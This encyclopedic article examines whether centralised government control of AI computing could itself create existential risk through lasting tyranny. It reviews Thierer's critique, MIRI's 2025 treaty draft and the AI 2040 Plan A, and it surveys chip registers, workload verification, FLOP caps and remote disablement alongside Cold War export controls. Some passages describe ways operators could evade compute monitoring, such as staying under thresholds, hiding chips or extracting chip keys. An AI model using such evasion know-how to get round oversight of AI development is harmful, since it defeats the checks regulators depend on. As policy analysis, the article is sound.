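# Centralised government control of computing as a source of existential risk

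## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Centralised government control of computing means that a state, or a body acting for several states, can monitor, ration or stop the use of computer hardware. Some researchers propose such control to protect against disasters from artificial intelligence (AI). Developers of the most capable systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and officials can find and count chips more easily than software. Critics answer that such control could itself cause a disaster.

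Suppose a government keeps a register of every advanced AI chip in its territory. Data centres report what they are running, and an agency can halt any large computation by sending a command to the hardware (remote disablement). The agency can stop a company from training a dangerous system. It can also cut off a university, a newspaper or an opposition party, while the army and the police keep all the computing they want. If officials used that advantage to end elections, and nobody outside the government had the means to resist, their rule might last for a very long time, perhaps permanently.

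### Terms

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Compute governance* covers all rules that steer AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute, including both a duty to report large training runs and an agency with the power to shut compute off. *Totalitarian rule* allows no independent source of power and seeks control over most of private and public life, whereas an ordinary dictator may leave churches, firms and families alone as long as they keep out of politics. *Lock-in* occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse.

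An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for an outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues). The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts these catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but stays in a terrible form.

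The idea that a stable tyranny would be an existential risk is as old as the term, and did not originate with opponents of AI regulation. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent insurrection, so that human development stops for good. He also described an intolerant world government that permits only a small part of what an advanced civilisation could achieve. He thought a small group might set one up if it controlled the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom judged permanent stagnation much less likely than sudden extinction. He gave "substantial probability" to the wider class of scenarios that includes the intolerant world government, though that class also includes takeover by a badly programmed AI.

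These definitions leave some cases open. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to define the term by loss of potential or by loss of expected value, which is the value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The choice matters for a tyranny that might eventually fall. If a world regime had a one in twenty chance of ever falling, humanity would keep some potential, since a good future would still be possible, but most of the expected value would be lost. The regime could therefore count as an existential catastrophe under a definition by expected value, even though it might not be permanent, while it might not count under a strict definition by potential.

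### Three claims

Critics of control make three different claims, often in the same paragraph, and each needs its own evidence.

The liberty claim is that control would restrict what people may build, run or say to one another. This is easy to support, since almost any licensing rule restricts somebody. But it is not a claim about existential risk, because a state can badly abuse a register of chips without doing lasting harm to humanity as a whole. The catastrophe claim is that control would make some existential catastrophe more likely. The stronger net-risk claim is that control would raise total existential risk, even after subtracting the catastrophes it would prevent.

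A person can accept the catastrophe claim and reject the net-risk claim, much as a doctor can admit that a vaccine has killed patients and still recommend it. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, ranks the concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems. Yet its *Extreme power concentration* lists, among the main arguments against working on that problem, the possibility that concentrated power would reduce other risks from AI.

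### The causal chain

For control of computing to end in a permanent tyranny, four things have to happen:

1. A state builds the instruments: registers of chips, ways to monitor their use, and the means to stop a computation.
2. Officials turn the instruments to purposes beyond the original one (function creep), or somebody seizes them.
3. Opponents of the people in charge lose their means of resistance, such as money, communications, allies in the army or AI systems of their own.
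4. The regime lasts, and neither a rival abroad nor a successor at home can undo it.

The fourth step requires a regime with power over the whole world, and both of Bostrom's tyrannies are world governments. A regime that controlled a single country for centuries would be terrible for its people, but the rest of humanity would keep its future unless that country came to dominate everyone else.

The second step has limited historical precedent in established democracies. 80,000 Hours concedes that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship and that mature ones almost never suffer coups. Its argument depends on a change that has not yet happened. Large undertakings today need many willing people (Amazon employs about 1.5 million), and leaders must persuade those people or at least avoid repelling them. A government or company with a sufficiently capable AI workforce could carry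 out such undertakings without their consent.

80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented story in which nobody stages a coup. After an AI breakthrough in 2029, the US government fears that China will overtake it and puts all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council. The leading company, Apex AI, secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 Apex wants a merger that would give one firm 60% of the compute behind American AI systems. The president proposes to block it, but the proposal fails after the council presents economic models that predict collapse. By 2035 the executives could take over the council openly but have no need to. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of this is. But it raises the possibility that a regulated company, rather than a power-hungry government,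 gains control of the body meant to regulate it.

A chain of events is only as probable as the product of its steps, where each step takes its probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have occurred:

P(permanent tyranny through control) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

If the four steps had probabilities of 80%, 30%, 25% and 10%, to use made-up numbers, the product would be 0.6%, or about one chance in 170. Raising the fourth number to 50% would give 3%. A story in which every step sounds plausible can therefore be improbable as a whole, though even a fraction of one percent matters when the loss is permanent.

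Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make the risk look too low. The steps are not independent, because a government that has already turned surveillance on its rivals is much more likely to disarm them. An analyst who forgets this will set the later probabilities too low, and could make almost any event look impossible by splitting the chain into more and more steps.

The product is not yet the risk that control *adds*. A permanent tyranny might arise without any control of compute, for instance if a private company or a general gained command of powerful AI, and control might make such a seizure harder. The catastrophe claim needs a difference between a world with control and a world without it. For the net-risk claim the comparison has to cover every kind of existential catastrophe:

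P(any existential catastrophe, given control) > P(any existential catastrophe, given no control)

If control added 0.6 percentage points of risk through tyranny but removed 2 points from uncontrolled AI, the catastrophe claim would be true and the net-risk claim false.

Centralised control could also lead to disaster without a tyrant. If one system can stop every advanced chip, a faulty update, a stolen key or a hostile intruder might stop them all at once, along with any hospitals, power grids and armies that depend on them. This route does not depend on the steps about seizure and opposition, and it could happen even if the officials in charge meant well. To count as existential, however, a failure would have to cause extinction or a collapse without recovery, or set off something else that did, such as a war. That is a demanding condition, because most failures end when engineers repair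 the system.

### Thierer's early statement of the case

In June 2023 Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published an early full statement of the argument, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He asked supporters of global control how practical it was, and whether efforts to address AI risks could create different and even bigger existential risks. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thierer's main target was Bostrom, whose "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that some future technology may devastate civilisation unless states police their populations far more closely.

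Thierer thought centralised control of computing was impractical. Governments were spending heavily to expand their computing, and he concluded that they would ignore any call to restrict it. US agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in the 2022 fiscal year, and the British government had announced £900 million for a research facility with one of the world's fastest classes of supercomputer. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. He argued that if inspectors cannot keep track of uranium, they are unlikely to keep track of code.

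His further argument, that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware, holds up less well today. It comes from a 2016 article, and Thierer himself describes the compute behind powerful systems as "enormous". The argument applies better to small systems, and to running some systems that others have already trained, than to the largest training runs.

Thierer gives four grounds for thinking that control could create bigger risks:

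- Surveillance of computing would open the way to "highly repressive state controls on communications, individual movement and other activities". He quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok: "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk."
- A country that froze its own AI capabilities would be exposed to hostile states that did not. Thierer calls this risk substitution, the replacement of one bad outcome by another.
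- States might enforce limits by sabotage. He cites Stuxnet, the malware with which the United States and Israel probably attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, and warns that similar attacks on AI programmes could escalate into wider conflict.
- Monitoring and bans would hold back inventions that reduce other dangers, partly because scientists under constant watch would fear for their trade secrets.

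Only the argument about repression follows the four steps of the chain. The other arguments concern war, military weakness and lost inventions, and they would apply to many kinds of AI ban, including ones that gave no government a central switch. Thierer does not explain why a repressive regime would last, and he puts no probability on it.

Thierer's answers to the two questions also conflict. If global control is unworkable, it can hardly support a global tyranny. He can reply that a surveillance system could miss some dangerous laboratories and still frighten a population, and that seems right for a single country. But a permanent world regime would need much tighter coverage, which he says nobody can achieve. His doubts about feasibility therefore weaken the case for lock-in, but not his warnings about sabotage and war.

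Thierer wants writers to keep "existential" for threats to the continued existence of humanity, because looser use inflates threats and makes people less alert to real ones. *Existential risk is badly named*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, makes a related complaint and prefers the terms "extinction risks" and "stagnation risks". Taken strictly, Thierer's rule excludes much of his own case, because a world tyranny, however cruel, does not threaten humanity's existence if billions of people go on living under it. The claim would then have to rest on war, on the loss of some invention that humanity needed to survive, or on a deadly failure of the control system. Bostrom's and Ord's broader definitions suit his argument better. Thierer himself departs from his rule when he quotes Tabarrok's line with approval and when he writes of an "existential risk" to individual nations that give up military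 AI.

He closes with a precedent from 1951, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected human life to end before the century was out unless, among other possibilities, a single government came to hold all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. This counts against Russell's confidence but is weak evidence of how large the danger was. Bostrom warned against inferring from past survival that humanity is resilient, because only survivors can make that inference.

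Thierer accepts narrow export controls against clearly hostile states, and he concedes that precautionary rules may be necessary for automated policing with facial recognition. Otherwise, he relies on constant communication between governments and developers and on "soft law", meaning informal norms and voluntary standards.

### What the state controls

When discussing surveillance, Thierer moves from monitoring research and computing to state control of communications and movement. He then compares Bostrom's proposal to a 1990s American plan for backdoors in encrypted systems, which are deliberate ways for someone other than the user to get in. These are different powers, and a government can have one without the others.

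A government that controls frontier AI chips, which developers need for the most capable systems, decides who may train and run those systems at scale. Most people never own such a chip, but their private conversations with AI services pass through them, so monitoring the chips would intrude on private life only if officials inspected the content of computations as well as their size. Control of all computers would extend to the phones and laptops in nearly every home. Limits on encryption, which scrambles messages and records to keep them private, let the state read what people write but don't stop them from using their computers. Control of networks lets the state filter what people see or cut them off from one another.

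Evidence about one of these powers does not automatically apply to another. Government shutdowns of mobile networks during protests show what control of networks can do, but a critic who cites them against a chip register needs a further argument. One such argument is that if developers learned to train dangerous systems on ordinary machines, a state determined to stop them would have to extend its control from data centres to all computers, and perhaps to the networks that link them and the encryption that hides their traffic. How far states would actually extend their control is a question about the second step of the chain. Supporters of control can make the opposite mistake if they treat the small number of people who own frontier chips as a guarantee that the policy will affect only those people, because enforcement might later need to reach everyone else.

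## How a government could control AI chips and data centres

A programmer can copy a trained AI model and send it abroad within hours, but the chips that trained it fill a building, use as much electricity as a town and came from one of a handful of suppliers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) based compute governance on this contrast in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They name four properties that make compute easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, very few firms can make the chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories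 worldwide produced the more advanced classes, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated that production.

Sastry and colleagues think governments could use these properties to see who is building what, to steer chips towards useful work, and to enforce rules. They disagree about which of these policies would be desirable, and they list the centralisation of power among the risks. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

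Officials care about what an AI system can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. A small model built for one military or biological task may be dangerous yet need little compute. As algorithms improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed limit on FLOP gradually allows more capable systems.

### The instruments

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveyed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each on a four-point scale. "Deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. The table applies his ratings to seven instruments, from least to most intrusive.

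| Instrument | What the state learns | What it can stop | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of factories and buyers | Who makes, buys and holds chips | Sales to unlicensed buyers | Near-term |
| Inspection | Whether a site matches its owner's declaration | Nothing directly, but it supplies evidence for penalties | Deployable |
| Location checks | Roughly where each chip is | Use of smuggled chips, if the chip locks itself | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
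| Reporting of training runs | Who trains large models, and with how much compute | Large runs, if the law also requires a licence | Deployable |
| Workload verification | Whether chips are training a model or running one, and perhaps which model and for what | Undeclared training | Deployable with honest operators; the strongest methods require R&D |
| Caps on training FLOP | How much computation a run has used | Runs above the limit | A legal cap backed by reports is deployable; meters on chips require R&D |
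| Remote disablement | Whether a chip still has permission to run | Any use of the chip | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

A chip register would work much like a car register. The factory would give each chip an identity, and owners would report when they sell, move or destroy it. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, could check their customers' identities as banks do, although a customer rejected by one company could split the work among several others. The register would give officials a modest new power to decide who may own the equipment.

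Inspectors visit a site, count the chips and compare the total with the register. This takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also gives the state a right of entry and lets it see any trade secrets inside. Electricity meters help to find large sites, but they can't distinguish AI training from other uses, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms.

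Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a reply that takes four milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Using several servers narrows the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. A location check becomes a means of control if the chip stops working outside approved territory.

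Reporting requirements have legal precedents. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs until the next president revoked it in January 2025. These rules depend on self-reported figures. A developer can also stay below a threshold by improving an existing model, by training a small model to imitate a larger one, or by using more compute when the model runs instead of when it trains.

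Workload verification is meant to catch such false reports. Software that looks at power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A stronger method uses network taps, devices that record the data passing in and out of a group of chips. A separate computer then re-runs a random sample of the work and compares the results. If it re-runs one computation in a thousand, an operator who hides 1,000 forbidden computations has about a 37% chance of going undetected, and one who hides 5,000 has less than a 1% chance.

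The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, studies how to verify what AI chips are being used for. Its paper *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that other groups have built prototype taps. MIRI tested a simpler approach, which limits the data that may pass between groups of chips. It found that these limits hamper the training of AI models and the running of trained models to different degrees, which makes it possible to tell the two apart without reading the data.

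Taps on data-centre traffic give the state much more power than it needs to check training. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* says this traffic could prove that operators run only approved models and do not use them for forbidden purposes, such as domestic mass surveillance. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the design as "a versatile platform for a wide variety of verification goals". Whoever writes the list of forbidden purposes therefore decides what the equipment looks for. Equipment that protects citizens by enforcing a ban on mass surveillance could also enforce a ban on political satire.

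A government can cap training FLOP by law and police the cap through reports and inspections. Enforcing it in hardware requires chips that count their own operations and stop at the limit. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that many AI developers use, already contains counters, but they were designed for debugging and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. Governments might instead slow the connections between chips to prevent anyone from assembling a large cluster. Better training methods are making that approach less effective. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

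Most designs for remote disablement use a cryptographic licence on the chip that an authority has to renew. When the licence lapses, the chip slows down or stops. In one scheme it drops to 1% of its normal performance. The authority can therefore stop a chip by declining to renew its licence, without sending a command. Remote disablement gives the broadest power of all the instruments, since a chip without a licence is useless for every purpose, lawful or not. Ansari expects many states to reject it because it would give a foreign government leverage over them.

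Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. The most dangerous mechanisms also tend to be the least mature. Today's mechanisms give a government information and some say over who buys or rents chips, but no government has the means to stop any advanced chip it chooses, anywhere in the world, from one office. A state can already close a data centre on its own soil by sending the police or cutting the electricity. A remote switch would let it stop chips abroad as well, and it would need fewer people willing to carry out the order.

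### The 2025 draft agreement

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers proposed a treaty that would use almost all of these instruments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) starts from the view that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe. The treaty would therefore stop the development of superintelligence until somebody does, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

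The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues keep the council small on purpose, so that it can change the rules quickly. Training runs would fall into three classes:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement prohibits training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and coalition authorities monitor the run.
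- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

The upper threshold is a tenth of the figure at which the EU's extra duties begin, so the draft would outlaw new training runs that European law treats as too small to pose a systemic risk.

To make the limits enforceable, the coalition would gather the world's AI chips into monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity data, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that in practice. A hidden group of 16 would then reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper threshold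 of 10^24.

Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, so it can begin with methods that Ansari rates as deployable. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips later, because these would allow more uses with fewer intrusive visits. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they say that advances in AI would weaken it and that the political will is missing.

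As well as controlling chips, the coalition would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would weaken the FLOP limits. It would also ban research that would undermine verification. Narrow fields such as self-driving cars would be exempt. States would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. In the middle class of training runs, inspectors would permit only approved methods and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence of forbidden research.

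Scher and colleagues think a ban on this research is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so the state would have to watch relatively few people, at least at first. But the state would be policing what scientists may investigate, which is a different kind of power from control over hardware. The estimate also covers only people, and AI systems that can do research would make the ban harder to enforce.

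The coalition would first impose export controls on countries that refused to join, then sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. The restrictions would end only after years of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and once other conditions were met, such as strong protection against misuse.

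### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his team of forecasters at the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story that they present as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, American and Chinese action slows AI development without halting it, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because the few companies that design or make them are in the US, China or countries under their influence. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the power demand of large data centres. The team estimates that this search would find 98.5% of them. Both governments move the chips they find into licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each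 side's auditors can check what the other is doing.

If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 300,000, enough to fill a very large data centre. The team calculates that a government that hid this share and used it to develop military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The 1.5% and the decade are both forecasters' estimates, and no government has attempted such a search. Alexander says the monitoring technology is one to two years away, but he has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he has an interest in its success. His estimate is compatible with Ansari's much longer one for secure meters, because engineers can fit taps and bandwidth limits around existing chips.

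Alexander lists the chip rules in a later post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need further permission to resell chips. Operators that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they are running. Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time, with cruder switches until that software is ready.

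Both governments set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, but have no real vote. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans, while closely guarded AI systems work on alignment. Governments confine the most advanced AI-assisted industry to heavily monitored special economic zones, which extends supervision from data centres to part of the physical economy. Around 2040, they give AI systems they have come to trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to run ordinary policy.

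After 2030, the two governments would no longer allow large companies to train new open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. A company can add safeguards to a model it hosts, but it cannot impose them on copies that others have downloaded. Nobody would search private computers for old models. Alexander accepts that the ban would still restrict people's freedom.

Companies would have to publish the algorithms behind their models, to prevent the ban from concentrating control of AI. Any firm with as much compute could then build a comparable model. The team predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident, partly because a government could adopt the ban without requiring companies to publish their algorithms.

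The plan also calls for zero data retention in consumer AI services, meaning that providers would keep no record of what people ask and receive. This would give users more privacy than they have now, but it is hard to reconcile with verification by taps, because a checker can re-run a conversation only if some record of it is kept until the check. Designers might keep that record sealed inside the data centre, or find a proof that reveals nothing about its contents, and the promise to users depends on whether they succeed. The rule would also not cover every use of AI. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of the plan said that it would still work if zero retention covered a much larger share of use and the open-weight ban were dropped.

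MIRI's position remains stricter. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen. But he doubted that it would work as written, and hoped that attempting it might persuade world leaders to shut down development altogether.

### From data centres to personal machines

Both proposals leave ordinary phones and laptops alone, which is possible only while such machines are of little use for training advanced AI. A simple ratio shows how long that might last:

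share of devices needed = compute needed to train the model ÷ compute available from all consumer devices

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Assuming a round figure of 8 billion devices, somebody would have to link 400 to 800 million of them. Ordinary chips have too little memory, and the connections between them are slow. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used AI chips in different places. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government conscripting enough devices, but not doing so in secret.

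If the amount of consumer hardware doubled, the share would fall to 2.5–5%. Plan A's response begins when production seems on course to reach about twice its present level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI set off an economic boom. Governments could then introduce cap-and-trade, which limits total production and lets manufacturers buy and sell permits. Alternatively, manufacturers could sell unlimited numbers of consumer chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI. Governments could also combine the two approaches by capping only the old design.

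Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. Buyers would pay a higher price for a while, unless the redesign came in time. The redesign matters more for control than the higher price does, because every new phone and laptop would contain a restriction on what its owner can compute. Somebody would have to define the forbidden kind of computation and update the definition as methods changed.

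Better algorithms also reduce the share of devices needed. Halving the compute that a model needs has the same effect on that share as doubling the number of devices. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year. The 5–10% would fall to around 1% after three years and to less than 0.01% after ten. That would be between 400,000 and 800,000 of the 8 billion devices, and a criminal network that had hijacked that many computers might have enough compute. This estimate leaves out the difficulty of coordinating so many slow machines. It also applies to a fixed level of ability, so it matters only if a model at that level is dangerous.

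Plan A recognises the problem. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once people can train a dangerous AI on the hardware of a university department, the US and China could no longer verify a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Stopping the trend entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. Plan A aims instead to finish the work within a decade or two, before such measures are needed. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that makes algorithms more efficient. If that research continued, their coalition could keep up only by lowering its thresholds, and the limit of 16 chips would fall towards what small laboratories, and eventually hobbyists, own.

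In the discussion beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader thought that limits on data centres would fail because researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but gave no evidence for the figure. If that is right, limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and governments would have less reason to police research or personal computers.

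One of the plan's authors objected that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to restrictions if there was political will for them and governments could limit the harm. Another participant argued that secrecy could also remove the basis for the agreement, because if only Washington and Beijing knew of an extremely efficient method, each could run superintelligent systems without the other noticing.

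Existing models could lead a government to police personal computers even if training remained expensive. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, and an open-weight model stays in circulation after its developer stops making new ones. If one of these models turned out to be dangerous, controls on training would come too late. Officials could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, but copies on private computers would remain. To reach those copies, a government would have to search the computers, filter the networks between them or require manufacturers to block the model in the hardware. Plan A includes no such search, and it bans new open-weight models partly to avoid ever needing one.

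## Export limits on computers from the Cold War to AI chips

Since the 1940s the United States has restricted which computers its rivals may buy. For most of that time, officials had to decide which computers were too powerful to export while computers got faster every year. Their record is evidence about whether state controls on computing only grow once they exist, as some fear.

### CoCom and the first supercomputer rules

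In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Members worked from a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's exports. According to the Stanford University study *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), almost every computer sold to a communist country until the mid-1980s needed Washington's explicit approval. Washington's readiness to approve sales depended on politics. The Ford administration let an American company sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, and the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled similar sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

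Goodman and colleagues judged the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations", because they knew of few cases in which a hostile state had secretly obtained a powerful Western computer. In a report for the US Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point to the "woeful" state of Soviet-bloc technology after 1989. That is weaker evidence, since a planned economy might have fallen behind without any embargo. The policy was also easy to enforce by later standards, because the world had few supercomputers and American firms made nearly all of them.

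By the early 1980s, manufacturers in many countries were selling millions of personal computers through so many shops and dealers that officials had no practical way to keep them out of the Soviet bloc. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first group of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT. From then on, the rules distinguished mass-market computers from a small class of high-performance machines.

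Japan had begun to build its own supercomputers, so in 1984 it and the United States agreed to coordinate their sales. At first they listed the ten or so fastest machines by name. Some foreign buyers had to accept safeguards, which could include round-the-clock surveillance, checks on the computer's activity records and limits on who could use it. Today's proposals to verify what AI chips are doing have the same aim, but the 1980s safeguards relied more on people and covered far fewer sites.

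CoCom dissolved in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on whom to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is voluntary, and no member can veto another's sale.

### A speed limit for computers

In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced the list of names with a number. Any computer rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more counted as a supercomputer. The rating came from a formula, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out in three steps:

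1. Work out how fast each processor calculates, from the time it takes to do basic arithmetic. For a processor that handles only whole numbers, the rate is 1 ÷ (3 × *t*), where *t* is the time in microseconds for one addition. If an addition takes 0.01 microseconds, the rate is about 33 MTOPS.
2. Adjust the rate for word length, the number of bits the processor handles at once.
3. Combine the adjusted rates of all the processors in the machine.

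An exporter could calculate the figure from a machine's specifications without running a program, which made the rule easy to apply. But the figure described the machine's theoretical performance, and it applied to one machine at a time.

The government then raised the limit seven times in eight years. The table shows the main figures. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. The later rows give the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

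| Decision | Limit (MTOPS) | What the limit governed | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Sales without a licence to civilian buyers in tier 3 | Not comparable |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | As above | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | As above | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | As above, now including military buyers | 1.4 |
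| January 2001 | 85,000 | As above | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | As above | 2.2 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the tier 3 limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary hardware kept overtaking each new limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. In 1991, the rules had classed a machine with a thirtieth of that power as a supercomputer. The F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, was designed on a 958 MTOPS machine.

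In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new unit, weighted teraflops (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). In 2011 it moved to raise the limit in the new unit too.

### When is a computer uncontrollable?

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study to find out where the limit should be. Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit is justified only if some important military problems can't be solved well without powerful computers and hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and that it is workable only if the computers have features that allow effective control.

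A useful export limit falls between two levels of computing power. The lower bound is the power of machines that are already too widespread to control. The upper bound is the power needed for the least demanding military use that requires more than the lower bound. A limit set below this range burdens exporters without keeping computers from anyone, and a limit set above it allows the export of computers the government wanted to restrict.

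In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound for an export limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a cluster of military research uses starting at about 7,000 and a cluster of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance, at about 10,000. That left room for a limit, but they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Machines whose export could not be controlled would then be powerful enough for both clusters.

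Goodman returned to the question in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), which concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". High-performance computers had many military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was very important, that a hostile state would probably pursue, and that controls could severely delay.

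The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was not persuaded that the hardware had become uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for the Stanford figures. The study had treated a computer as uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, and had claimed, without calculating the cost, that tracking such machines was no longer affordable. GAO's own inquiries suggested that countries such as China could not easily buy unrestricted machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers. American subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar export controls.

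The two sides were partly measuring different things. GAO asked whether a rival could buy a comparable machine from another country's suppliers. Goodman and colleagues asked whether American machines would leak through resellers and second-hand sales. They also treated controllability as a matter of how much government and industry were willing to spend on tracking, so a machine counted as uncontrollable in 1995 if nobody thought controlling it was worth the cost.

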